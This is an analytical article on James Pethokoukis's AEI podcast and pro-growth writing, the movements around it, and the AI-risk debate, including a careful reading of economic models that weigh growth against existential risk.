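# Jim Pethokoukis's "Political Economy" podcast among the pro-growth movements, and its critics on AI

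## The podcast, its host and the movements around it

*Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* is a podcast from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. In each episode, James Pethokoukis, a journalist turned policy analyst, interviews a guest for roughly half an hour, usually an economist or a policy researcher. On the podcast, and in a newsletter, a blog and a book, he argues that growth driven by new technology is the best route to a better and safer society. He includes AI among the technologies that a country should want sooner.

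Two groups of critics reject that conclusion. AI safety critics fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, so they consider speed itself dangerous. Critics on the labor left expect owners and large firms to take the gains while workers and communities suffer the harms.

The show is older than the current argument about AI. AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* page on Apple Podcasts gives its active years as 2012 to 2025 and lists 201 episodes, but the full run is longer. In the show's feed on the directory PodcastAI, an interview from February 2025 is number 321, and nine more followed that year, which would put the total at about 330.

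Pethokoukis graduated from Northwestern University and its Medill School of Journalism. He was business editor and economics columnist of *U.S. News & World Report* from 1997 to 2008, according to AEI's 2014 biography, *James Pethokoukis*, and then wrote a Washington column for Reuters Breakingviews, the news agency's commentary arm. The Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis* page lists him as a senior fellow at AEI, editor of its AEIdeas blog and a contributor to the business channel CNBC. He also writes a Substack newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, and in 2023 he published *The Conservative Futurist*, a book-length version of his case. He approaches growth economics as a reporter, interviewing the people who build the models and write the papers.

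### The broadcast record

Pethokoukis released twelve episodes of *Political Economy* in 2025. The dates and subjects below come from the episode notes in the show's feed on Ricochet, a center-right media network.

| Date in 2025 | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | James Coleman | Infrastructure and environmental permitting |
| February 4 | Michael Strain | The state of the US economy |
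| February 11 | Andrew Leigh | Economics in human history |
| March 25 | Mark Warshawsky | Social Security |
| April 7 | Derek Scissors | Tariffs and trade with China |
| June 10 | Andrew Biggs | Retirement savings |
| June 18 | Deirdre McCloskey | The ideas behind the American Revolution |
| July 8 | Edward Glaeser | Housing supply |
| July 17 | Christopher Scalia | Novels for conservatives |
| August 19 | Mackenzie Eaglen | Military preparedness |
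| September 30 | Tobias Peter | The housing shortage |
| November 11 | Hal Brands | Allies, autocrats and AI |

Only one of the twelve episode titles names AI, and AI is a secondary topic in that episode. The guest, Brands, is a historian of foreign policy, and the notes describe a conversation about America's changing relations with its allies, in which emerging technology comes up as part of the competition with China. The notes for Eaglen's episode mention automation in passing. Listeners in 2025 would have learned a fair amount about Social Security from the show, but very little about its host's views on AI.

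Three episodes from 2024 come closer to the subject, though only the first is mainly about AI. In May Pethokoukis asked Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, how governments should approach AI, and his notes called the policy debate "a guessing game on all sides." In August he talked with Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, about Taiwan's hold on production of the most advanced chips, the hardware on which AI runs. In November Tony Mills, who directs AEI's technology center, discussed federal support for research, an older interest of Pethokoukis's, and how far that support had blurred into industrial policy.

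A longer view comes from the *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* episode list on the language-learning site LanguaTalk, which reaches back to April 2021. Leaving out one three-minute duplicate, it holds 99 episodes, and four of their titles name AI, one in each year from 2022:

- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, on thinking about AI (March 2022)
- Brent Orrell on how workers can prepare for an AI economy (April 2023)
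- Howell on regulation (May 2024)
- Brands (November 2025)

Technology features far more in the early part of that list than in the later part. In 2021 and 2022 Pethokoukis interviewed people about fusion power, geothermal energy, private spaceflight, synthetic biology, the end of Moore's law and the productivity of research. After that, the interviews were increasingly about taxes, families, schools and entitlements.

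Episodes also became less frequent. The show's blurb still invites listeners to tune in "each week," which was about right in 2021, when 33 episodes came out between late April and mid-December. There were 28 in 2022, then 16, 10 and 12 over the next three years.

The podcast has probably lapsed, as no episode seems to have followed the Brands interview. The interview was still the newest item on LanguaTalk's list in April 2026. AEI's lists of Pethokoukis's latest work from September to November 2026 show no new episode either, although each covers only half a dozen items and could have missed one.

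### The sister podcast and the blog

Pethokoukis continued the interviews on *Faster, Please! — The Podcast*, which he publishes under his own name through his Substack newsletter. He writes in *Faster, Please!* that its aim is to make the world better "by accelerating scientific discovery, technological innovation, and economic growth." This aim is narrower and more openly partisan than AEI's promise of "important and interesting issues of the day."

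The show reached episode 113 on November 20, 2026, according to the list of recent work that AEI printed beside Pethokoukis's *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026). Episode 105 had appeared on September 17, so the newer podcast was by then close to the weekly schedule that *Political Economy* once kept. Some guests have appeared on both shows, including Chelsea Follett, Sebastian Mallaby and Shuting Pomerleau. James Coleman discussed permitting on both, first in the episode that opened *Political Economy*'s 2025 season and then in episode 113 of the newer podcast.

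AI gets much more time here. On November 20, 2025, nine days after the Brands episode, Pethokoukis published an interview with Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, about what would happen if AI systems could do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. In March 2026 he talked with the policy analyst Dean Ball about self-improving AI and the chance that Washington might nationalize AI companies; that was number 94, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Age of AI, an update*. Of the five episodes from April to July 2026 in Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!* feed on the German site radio.de, four concern AI:

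- the economist Daniel Rock on the future of work
- the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on jobs and productivity
- Mallaby on his biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind
- Pomerleau on data centers and electricity prices

The emphasis varies, though. Most of Pethokoukis's episodes over the winter of 2025–26 covered space, nuclear power and climate, and the three from November 2026 covered life before industrialization, space settlement and permitting.

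The other main outlet is the AEIdeas blog, where Pethokoukis wrote at least nine posts on AI or robots between September 16 and November 30, 2026. That is more than twice as many as the AI titles *Political Economy* produced in four and a half years. On the blog he defends optimism about AI in the long run but has low expectations for the next few years. He asked readers for patience in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026), and again two months later in the post on business. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 Shows an AI Revolution Still Getting Started*, highlighted the word "early" in the company's account of how firms were adopting its products. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts,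 practiced forecasters and the general public, in which about 80 percent of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

He had told Davidson much the same on the podcast, saying that test scores were interesting but that he was watching how businesses were starting to use the technology.

Pethokoukis's tone varies by outlet, so it matters which one is quoted. He has discussed AI regulation on both podcasts. The AEI notes for Howell's episode stress how unpredictable AI is and how much everyone is guessing. On the other podcast, he interviewed Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. That episode's introduction, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *My chat with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, describes "AI doomers" who "proselytize their catastrophic message" and puts scare quotes around existential risk,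 the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Read alone, each introduction would give a different impression of his position. Most of his argument about AI now appears in *Faster, Please!* and on AEIdeas, and little of it was ever on *Political Economy*.

### Four movements

Pethokoukis opens nearly every *Faster, Please!* episode by greeting his "fellow pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers." The last term comes from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who in the 1970s proposed "up" as an alternative to left and right. Pethokoukis uses it for people who welcome technology-driven growth, and he calls those who prefer limits and caution Down Wingers. "Progress" and "abundance" name two neighboring movements, and two other movements belong with them.

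Progress studies began with an essay in *The Atlantic* in July 2019, "We Need a New Science of Progress." Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that no academic field studied why some places and periods advance so much faster than others. They wanted one that would also give practical advice, such as how to fund research. The movement consists largely of writers, small institutes and magazines, and is the most scholarly of the four.

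Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter in 2022 among people writing under pseudonyms. Its followers want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible, and regard most attempts to slow it as a mistake. The name is a jab at effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many of the AI safety critics come from. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that the best known of the e/acc writers, "Beff Jezos," was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

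Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and published it on the firm's website in October 2023. He treats technology as the main source of human improvement and wants inventors and markets left free to produce more of it. Others quickly rallied around the manifesto. Pethokoukis has interviewed Andreessen.

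The abundance agenda comes mostly from liberals. Derek Thompson used the phrase in *The Atlantic* in January 2022, and in March 2025 he and Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* published *Abundance*, the book that made the phrase famous. They argue that zoning, permitting and procurement rules, many of them written by liberals, keep America from building enough homes, power lines and railways. They want to remove those barriers and have a government that can deliver things as well as regulate them. The agenda includes new technology but focuses mainly on physical construction.

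### What the guest lists can show

The guest list of *Political Economy* suggests some links to these movements, but rather few. Cowen came on in May 2022 to talk about spotting talent. Virginia Postrel had appeared a month earlier. Her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* divided people into those who welcome open-ended change and those who want to control it, a clear forerunner of Up Wing and Down Wing. Andreessen lists both Postrel and McCloskey among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto. Follett, who edits a website on human progress for the libertarian Cato Institute, appeared in 2023. Between April 2021 and November 2025, the show had no episode with Collison, Andreessen, Verdon, Klein or Derek Thompson.

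The podcast overlaps with the abundance agenda more in subject than in people. Three of the twelve interviews in 2025 (Coleman, Glaeser and Peter) are about what stops Americans from building things.

The guest list is decent evidence of what interested the host and whom he could reach, and also, perhaps mainly, of where he worked. At least nine of the twelve guests in 2025 held a post at AEI, and several of them had a new book or paper to discuss. Howell, Miller and Mills were AEI fellows too. Someone's absence from the list is therefore very little evidence of what Pethokoukis thinks of them.

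Pethokoukis does not necessarily agree with the guests he invites. He hosted Daniel Deudney's case against expansion into space in a 35-minute episode in June 2021, and Robert Zubrin's case for it in a 29-minute episode seven months later. After some readers told him that he spent too little time on the downsides of AI, he responded with a *Faster, Please!* episode with James Miller, a Smith College economist who calls himself a "free-market AI doomer." Miller had trusted markets for most of his career, but he told Pethokoukis that he now expected them to push AI forward until it destroyed humanity. The *Faster, Please!* notes on the site PlayPodcasts summarize the episode.

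Pethokoukis greets abundance supporters as allies at the top of his podcast, but in September 2026 some people in the abundance movement were calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he attributed the calls to an aversion to risk and disruption found across the political spectrum, and said they had been inevitable.

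## What the books, manifestos and interviews say

In *The Conservative Futurist*, Pethokoukis argues that America missed out on decades of technological progress, partly through its own choices. He calls this the Great Downshift, a slowdown in innovation and economic growth that began in the early 1970s and has continued since, with a few false recoveries. According to *Accelerating to Where?*, The New Atlantis' review of the book, he places the turning point around 1972, the year of the last crewed Moon landing, or 1973, when a long recession started.

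He estimates that if productivity had kept growing at its postwar rate, the US economy would have reached $40 trillion by the time he wrote, instead of $20 trillion, and the median household would have earned $140,000 instead of $70,000. Those figures appear in another review, The American Conservative's *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* The first is more plausible than it looks, since an extra 1.4 percentage points of growth a year would make an economy twice as large after fifty years as it would otherwise have been. The second also assumes that middle incomes would have risen as fast as output.

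Some of the causes Pethokoukis lists for the slowdown were nobody's fault. Oil prices quadrupled after 1973, and inventors had already found the easiest ideas. Other causes were political. Governments made it hard to build reactors, fast trains, supersonic aircraft and city housing. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, utilities completed barely half of the 129 approved nuclear projects. Pethokoukis also cites a study that found the economy could be nearly four times larger if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. The study counts from an earlier date, but it is still hard to see how regulation alone could have reduced output by more than the whole slowdown did. Economists still disagree about what happened in the 1970s, so nobody knows how much growth a change of policy would bring back.

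Pethokoukis's remedies include more public research, over $1 trillion in infrastructure repairs, and looser zoning. He also wants to change the culture, partly through more science fiction about futures worth having, because he argues that people who expect a terrible future will not work for a better one.

Up Wing and Down Wing are labels for these attitudes, and Pethokoukis considers the split between them more important for America than the one between left and right. His *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* quotes the book on where each side puts the burden of proof. Down Wingers put it on whoever takes the risk, so a new technology has to wait until people understand what it might do to daily life and the environment. Up Wingers accept "calculated risk-taking" and put the burden "on the defender of stasis."

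A burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way, as is often the case with advanced AI. Under the Up Wing rule, companies could keep building while their opponents looked for proof of danger. That is reasonable for most inventions, because a country can ground a faulty aircraft and fix it. Safety critics think one failure of advanced AI might leave nobody able to fix anything, so the proof could come too late. The word "calculated" may leave room for that worry, but the passage gives no method of calculation.

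The labels also lump together people with very different reasons. When New York State imposed a one-year moratorium on the largest new data centers in July 2026, Pethokoukis took it as evidence, in *FP! Week In Review #41*, that the Down Wingers would not easily retreat. A resident worried about electricity bills and a researcher who fears human extinction would both count as Down Wingers, but addressing one's concern would not address the other's.

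### Where the movements differ

The neighboring movements want growth too, but they disagree about what the state should do to produce it and how dangerous AI is.

| | Pethokoukis | Techno-Optimist Manifesto | Progress studies | e/acc | Abundance agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of government | Pay for research and infrastructure, then let markets lead | Leave markets free; avoid central planning | Provide sound governance | Stay out of the way | Build things as well as regulate them |
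| Public research money | More | Almost no discussion | Find out which ways of funding science work | No shared position | More, with less paperwork and bolder grants |
| Regulation | Defenders of the status quo must make their case | Reject the precautionary principle | Keep what makes technology safer | Oppose most limits on AI | Cut rules that block homes, energy and public works |
| Aim of growth | Higher incomes and the means to solve big problems | Material abundance and human greatness | Human well-being, safety included | More energy and more intelligence | Affordable basics and a government that delivers |
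| AI risk | Fear is the greater danger | Slowing AI costs lives | A real problem that people can solve | Learn the risks by building | No common position |

None of these movements has an official platform, so the entries are based on their best-known writers. The e/acc column is the least certain because much of that movement consists of jokes and slogans.

### The manifesto and the cost of delay

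Andreessen's manifesto came out two weeks after Pethokoukis's book, *The Conservative Futurist*. Pethokoukis wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a sentence in the manifesto, or even a word, that he disagreed with. Some of this was salesmanship, since Andreessen had supplied a blurb for the book and Pethokoukis was recommending the manifesto as a companion to it. But they do agree on a great deal. Both think that technology drives growth and that free markets are the best way to get more of it, and both deny promising a utopia.

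Before the manifesto, Andreessen wrote in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, that developing and spreading AI was "a moral obligation." In the manifesto, he wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that preventable deaths caused by the delay were "a form of murder." He also listed "existential risk" among the names for what he saw as a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society.

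In the interview, Pethokoukis brought up the passage about deaths without repeating the word "murder." He said that Andreessen had equated slowing AI with causing preventable deaths, and that some people found this extreme but he considered it "an obvious truth." He then asked Andreessen to defend it.

Andreessen answered mainly with the example of nuclear power. He argued that regulators had kept America from building reactors that could have replaced fossil fuels, and that millions of people worldwide still die each year from the smoke of wood and other biomass burned indoors. People in rich countries don't see those deaths, and he thought they also don't see the deaths of patients who lack medicines that AI would have helped to discover.

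This argument is partly sound. If a technology would save lives, delaying it leads to deaths, which people tend to overlook because nobody can name the victims. But neither man estimated how many deaths a given delay would cause. The smoke example is also weak, since poor households burn wood because they lack money and a reliable grid, and American reactor rules have little to do with either. The larger problem is that Andreessen counts only the unseen deaths caused by delay. If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, the people who might die in it are unseen too, and his principle gives no reason to leave them out.

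Andreessen replied to such worries that every technology since fire has been dangerous, and that people should use AI for good and deal with the harms as they go. He explained the worriers with an old idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers." Both groups supported Prohibition, the Baptists because they thought alcohol was evil and the bootleggers because they made money smuggling it. In his view, people who sincerely fear AI are giving cover to large companies that want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Some companies may well want such rules, but that has no bearing on whether the sincere people are right.

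Pethokoukis's complete agreement with the manifesto is a little odd given his views on government. In his essay on Andreessen's critics, he added that government still has "a big role to play," for example in open-ended research that companies tend to avoid. Andreessen says almost nothing about public research in the manifesto, although he helped write Mosaic, the browser that made his name, at a federally funded computing center.

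Still, the two positions are compatible, because a reader can agree with every sentence of a text and think it leaves out something important. Andreessen also did not sound opposed to all public spending when he spoke with Pethokoukis. He said that readers could take the manifesto as the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, and he recommended a column in which Ezra Klein objected to the many conditions attached to federal subsidies for chip factories. But a government that followed the manifesto would mostly avoid interfering, while one that followed the book would also have to fund laboratories.

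### Accelerationists and progress studies

Pethokoukis has also been sympathetic to e/acc. In 2024 he put five questions to Nadia Asparouhova, who researches the tech industry's political influence, after reading an Asparouhova article that described accelerationism as an overdue correction to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. PicoBlog's *A Quick Q&A on the 'effective accelerationism' (e/acc) movement with ... Nadia Asparouhova* reproduces the exchange from his newsletter.

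Asparouhova thought that many e/acc supporters would accept the need to develop powerful technology responsibly. But they believe that people learn what is dangerous by building things, and that nobody can design good safety rules without that experience. Asparouhova also advised focusing more on the movement's political function than on its slogans. The public leans toward caution because new technology is frightening, so somebody has to make the optimistic case, and e/acc deliberately exaggerates it. Voters and policymakers can then hear both sides and decide.

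This is a good argument for including accelerationists in the debate, but not for doing what they want. It also presents a milder version of e/acc than the founders did. Verdon and his fellow authors borrowed their language from thermodynamics and measured a civilization's progress largely by how much energy it could use. Pethokoukis usually justifies growth by its effects on people's incomes and health.

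Jason Crawford, a leading writer in progress studies, wrote *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* for his blog, The Roots of Progress, shortly after the fight over control of OpenAI in November 2023. He was tired of effective altruists ("EA" in the title) focusing on disaster. He loved the boldness of e/acc but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes," and he thought people building an abundant future would need real answers about risk and governance.

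Crawford mainly argued that safety "is a part of progress, not something opposed to it." People achieve it through good engineering and governance, just as they achieve speed or low cost. He called his attitude solutionism, the view that problems are real and people can solve them. He later added that the essay was not an argument against concern about existential risk.

Pethokoukis's definition of Up Wing, "solution-oriented future optimism," is close to this, but on AI he has often sounded more like e/acc. Crawford rejected a "pedal to the metal" approach, and the reviewer in The New Atlantis used the same phrase for what Pethokoukis recommends for AI and several other technologies. Crawford also asked his allies to deal honestly with counterarguments. Pethokoukis invites critics onto his podcast, but in print he often writes about what sort of people they are. In August 2026 he said that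 the "constellation of interests" that had called for social upheaval over climate change was now presenting AI as humanity's final enemy, which would not make advanced AI any safer even if it were true of every safety critic.

### The quarrel inside the abundance movement

Pethokoukis wanted to work with the abundance liberals before their movement had its famous book. In 2023, he complained to Andreessen about a column in which Klein had called Andreessen a "reactionary futurist." He thought Klein was dismissing decades of bad policy as a mere overcorrection. Pethokoukis said he could see himself working with Klein on nuclear energy and housing density, but was not sure Klein would want to work with him.

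Relations improved after that. Klein has named Pethokoukis as a counterpart on the right, and Virginia Postrel has called *The Conservative Futurist* and *Abundance* complements. In *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado*, Brink Lindsey (2024) included "conservative futurists" among the new movement's groups, along with "supply-side progressives" and "state capacity libertarians." Lindsey works at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that has done much to organize the movement.

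The partners mostly agree about physical things. The Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what?* ties abundance to the core inputs of an economy and the main items in a family's budget, such as a decent home near work. It treats late and over-budget public works as typical of what has gone wrong. Someone can agree with all of this without having a view on superintelligence.

Klein argued in a May 2026 column that the public benefits of AI would need deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power, according to a summary written by Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026). Pethokoukis trusts markets more to deliver those benefits.

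The fear of catastrophe then became a national issue. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and again called for a pause on advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, a senior employee of Anthropic, resigned because he thought self-improving AI might lead to human extinction.

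Two widely read writers associated with the abundance movement took fears about AI seriously. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) wanted to prevent a "reckless sprint" to self-improving AI. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) wrote that AI companies and researchers generally believed the technology could do great harm, perhaps even end the human race, unless they developed it more slowly.

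On September 21 Pethokoukis published his complaint that "techno-panic" had found a home in the abundance movement. It is not known whom he was answering, because AEI's summary of the post names nobody. Matthew Yglesias and Noah Smith had both written about the danger from AI within the previous week, but a permanent ban was not among the four aims Yglesias listed for his post. The summary's wording fits the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act much better. That bill is sponsored by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Sanders, who is hardly an abundance figure. So there is good evidence that the movement was arguing about AI risk that month, but much less that it had come to support a ban.

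Two weeks later, in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, Pethokoukis (2026) criticized the bill by name and explained the panic through science fiction. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humanity has destroyed its thinking machines and forbidden new ones, and Pethokoukis thinks AI "doomers" have borrowed the plot. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which civilization passes through a series of crises that look fatal, and the greater threat is that frightened people will act rashly. He argues that America is in such a crisis now. Years of slow growth have convinced many people that one person's gain must be another's loss, he says, and AI can help by speeding up growth.

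Yglesias had objected to this kind of argument three weeks earlier. He noticed that opponents of regulation either call the worriers weird or trace their fears to science fiction, and he asked skeptics to say what they doubted about the risk itself. The *Foundation* comparison also assumes that AI will turn out well. Asimov's characters can stay calm because a mathematician has calculated that they will probably survive, and nobody has done that for AI.

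Pethokoukis concedes that advanced AI can speed up the economy "even without progress toward beyond-human intelligence." If so, a good part of his economic case would still hold under a law that banned only superintelligence. He could answer that no legislator knows where to draw the line, or that China would not observe it, but those arguments concern enforcement and competition rather than whether the country needs superintelligence to prosper.

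*The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a critique from the left in The New Republic, describes the abundance movement's bipartisan strategy as a failure and objects to its ties to people on the right, including a conference speaker from the Manhattan Institute who had called for "deportation abundance."

### "Conservative" futurism

Some conservatives do not recognize the book's vision as theirs. The reviewer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, liked many of the proposals but pointed out that they would suit Barack Obama's voters as well as Mitt Romney's. Pethokoukis imagines a "Progress and Prosperity Party" that would unite these voters.

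The reviewer also disliked Pethokoukis's impatience with the past. Medieval builders worked on cathedrals they would never see finished because they had inherited the work and expected their descendants to continue it. If each generation scorns the one before, nobody has much reason to start a project that will take a century. That would be a problem for some of his grandest goals, such as new cities.

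A reviewer in The American Conservative, a magazine of the nationalist right, called Pethokoukis's vision "liberal futurism." The reviewer objected to his support for free trade and open immigration, and blamed the Reagan era, which Pethokoukis admires, for weakening the state and rewarding companies that made their money from patents and finance. The reviewer also found "no hint at all" in the book that government could play a positive part in future large projects. That is too strong, since the other reviewer found Pethokoukis calling for more public research and describing government money as crucial to infrastructure. He seems to want the state to pay for science and public works but not to choose which industries succeed.

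The more serious objection in The New Atlantis is that Pethokoukis leaves out politics. He hopes that people will argue less about religion, class and sex if they can work together on curing cancer and raising incomes. The reviewer replies that new technology creates political conflicts too, over issues such as surveillance, AI-generated pornography and artificial wombs. More wealth will not settle these conflicts, because people want different things and some of them will have to lose. A richer country can buy more AI surveillance, but it still has to decide who may use it and on whom.

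Pethokoukis defends the label in the book by describing himself as a custodian of the "classical liberal tradition," a phrase he takes from the columnist George Will. On this view, American conservatives exist to conserve a liberal and commercial society, and such a society keeps changing. This respectable position has a long history on the American right and gives him a fair claim to the word "conservative," but it does not help answer the reviewer's questions about surveillance or artificial wombs.

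He does not seem to have answered either reviewer directly. But in August 2026 he answered Gregory Conti, a Princeton political scientist who had attacked AI in *Compact*, a magazine associated with critics of liberalism on both left and right. In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, Pethokoukis (2026) took "strong issue" with any suggestion that conservatives should oppose present or future advances in the technology, and reminded readers that he had written a book about it.

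The argument on the right has continued. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in *The American Conservative* in September, Andrew Day (2026) urged Americans not to let polarization prevent careful thinking about the technology. Pethokoukis has long said that the important division cuts across left and right. It now does on AI, with Sanders and some of the nationalist right on the opposite side from him.

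## Growth models and the safety objection

A safety critic can accept most of what Pethokoukis says about incomes and health, but must contest his argument that faster AI would be safer AI. He made that argument in January 2025, in the Faster, Please! piece *AI acceleration*. He took it from an economics paper released a month earlier by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee known for a long essay predicting human-level AI by the late 2020s.

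Pethokoukis took from the paper that a society developing technology quickly spends less time in each dangerous phase, and that a richer society can afford more safety. To illustrate the first point, he said that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks. He concluded that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all."

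### What the paper assumes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate, the chance per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability that civilization survives is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to eventually fall toward zero fast enough.

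In the simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and the world has to pass through every level. The risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. The total risk X is therefore the integral of δ(A)/Ȧ over all levels of technology, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Faster progress reduces X, but if the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, because the world would face the same yearly hazard forever.

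This model gives no reason to think that advanced technology will be safe, so the authors add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society adopts risky technologies as they arrive, so the hazard rises. As the society gets richer, additional consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety and the hazard falls. The authors call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve," by analogy with pollution, which often gets worse and then better as a country develops.

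The curve depends on safety spending being effective enough that a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. It also depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number called γ, and in this model civilization has a chance of lasting only if γ is greater than 1. Most estimates are above 1, but the result relies heavily on this one number.

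Even then, the benefit of speed is modest. In the paper's simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The hazard doesn't start falling until about 2049. That date was chosen partly to make the graph clear, but it points to a problem. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, the most dangerous period could come before society is rich enough to be careful.

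Two further assumptions matter more for AI. One is that all technology speeds up together, whereas Pethokoukis was writing specifically about AI. In the paper's own example, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures keep improving on their old schedule, and the chance of survival drops to zero. The other assumption is that governments respond to risk as well as possible. The paper warns that with worse policy, the benefit of acceleration could shrink or reverse.

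They also deny that the paper argues against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe." They say readers might take Andreessen's manifesto, which claims that slowing AI causes deaths, to oppose strict rules in general, and that their paper offers no reasons for such a view. Pethokoukis, who had found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with, presented the paper as a version of a major point in his own book. He acknowledged that the argument favors targeted regulation over a broad slowdown. But he also remarked that rich countries sometimes regulate too much, although in the model their regulation is a large part of why they survive.

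### Ten steps at two speeds

Pethokoukis put no probabilities on his ten steps. Some invented ones show how much depends on where the danger comes from.

| Source of the risk | Chance of survival, ten steps in 5 years | Chance of survival, ten steps in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every year | 95% | 82% |
| 2% for every step, at any speed | 82% | 82% |
| 2% for every step, or 4% if rushed | 66% | 82% |
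| 1% for every year, plus 2% for every step, or 4% if rushed | 63% | 67% |

Pethokoukis is right if the danger recurs each year, as it does with a stockpile of nuclear weapons that someone might fire by accident. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Speed makes no difference to what they call transition risk, the danger of taking a step such as switching on a new kind of AI for the first time. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, speed is harmful. The last row combines all these effects, and the slow path is slightly safer, though a somewhat higher yearly risk would reverse the result.

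Transition risk is modeled in the same way, with a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any policy response, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is exactly 1, and raises total risk if ζ is above 1. In the rushed example, quadrupling the speed doubles the risk of each step, so ζ is 1.5.

A good policy response can make acceleration safer than this, because greater danger prompts more caution. With the simulation's parameter values, acceleration would lower the risk for any ζ below 5. But that applies only after society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which it has not yet done in the simulation. The result also relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for viruses. The authors say their formula exaggerates this advantage.

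Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2025) slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, presented the same month as Pethokoukis's essay, list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of acceleration on such risks ambiguous. AI surely involves state risk as well, since criminals can misuse a model for as long as it is available. But the danger that worries safety critics most, a new system that its makers cannot control, is a transition risk, the category where the paper gives Pethokoukis the least support.

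Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper in December 2025 and remained optimistic about growth. The new abstract says that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the revision by the business newsletter 2PM, this rate can also be finite. If risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, growth can be too fast as well as too slow. The paper offers a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, which hardly any safety critic wants, but it doesn't establish that AI is currently moving too slowly.

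### How much danger is growth worth?

In the same essay, Pethokoukis mentioned a paper that leads to more caution, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by g percent for every year of use but also has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone, and he asks how long people should keep it running.

Under his rule, people should continue until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption, reaches g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6.

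If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and it makes sense to use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With γ at 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, v equals 7 times consumption minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years. By then people have accepted about a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. The value of life, v, is already 6, so people should never turn the AI on.

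Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up," and the answer is also extremely sensitive to the other assumptions. With γ at 1, people would run the same AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they would refuse a one-time extinction risk much above 7 percent even for infinite wealth, because consumption can do them only a limited amount of good.

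People would accept much more risk, however, if AI also lengthened their lives. In a second version of the model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2, they would accept at most a 4.9 percent risk in return for 10 percent growth. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, they would accept up to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. Pethokoukis reported this exception, which is the best support in either paper for the view that delay can be deadly.

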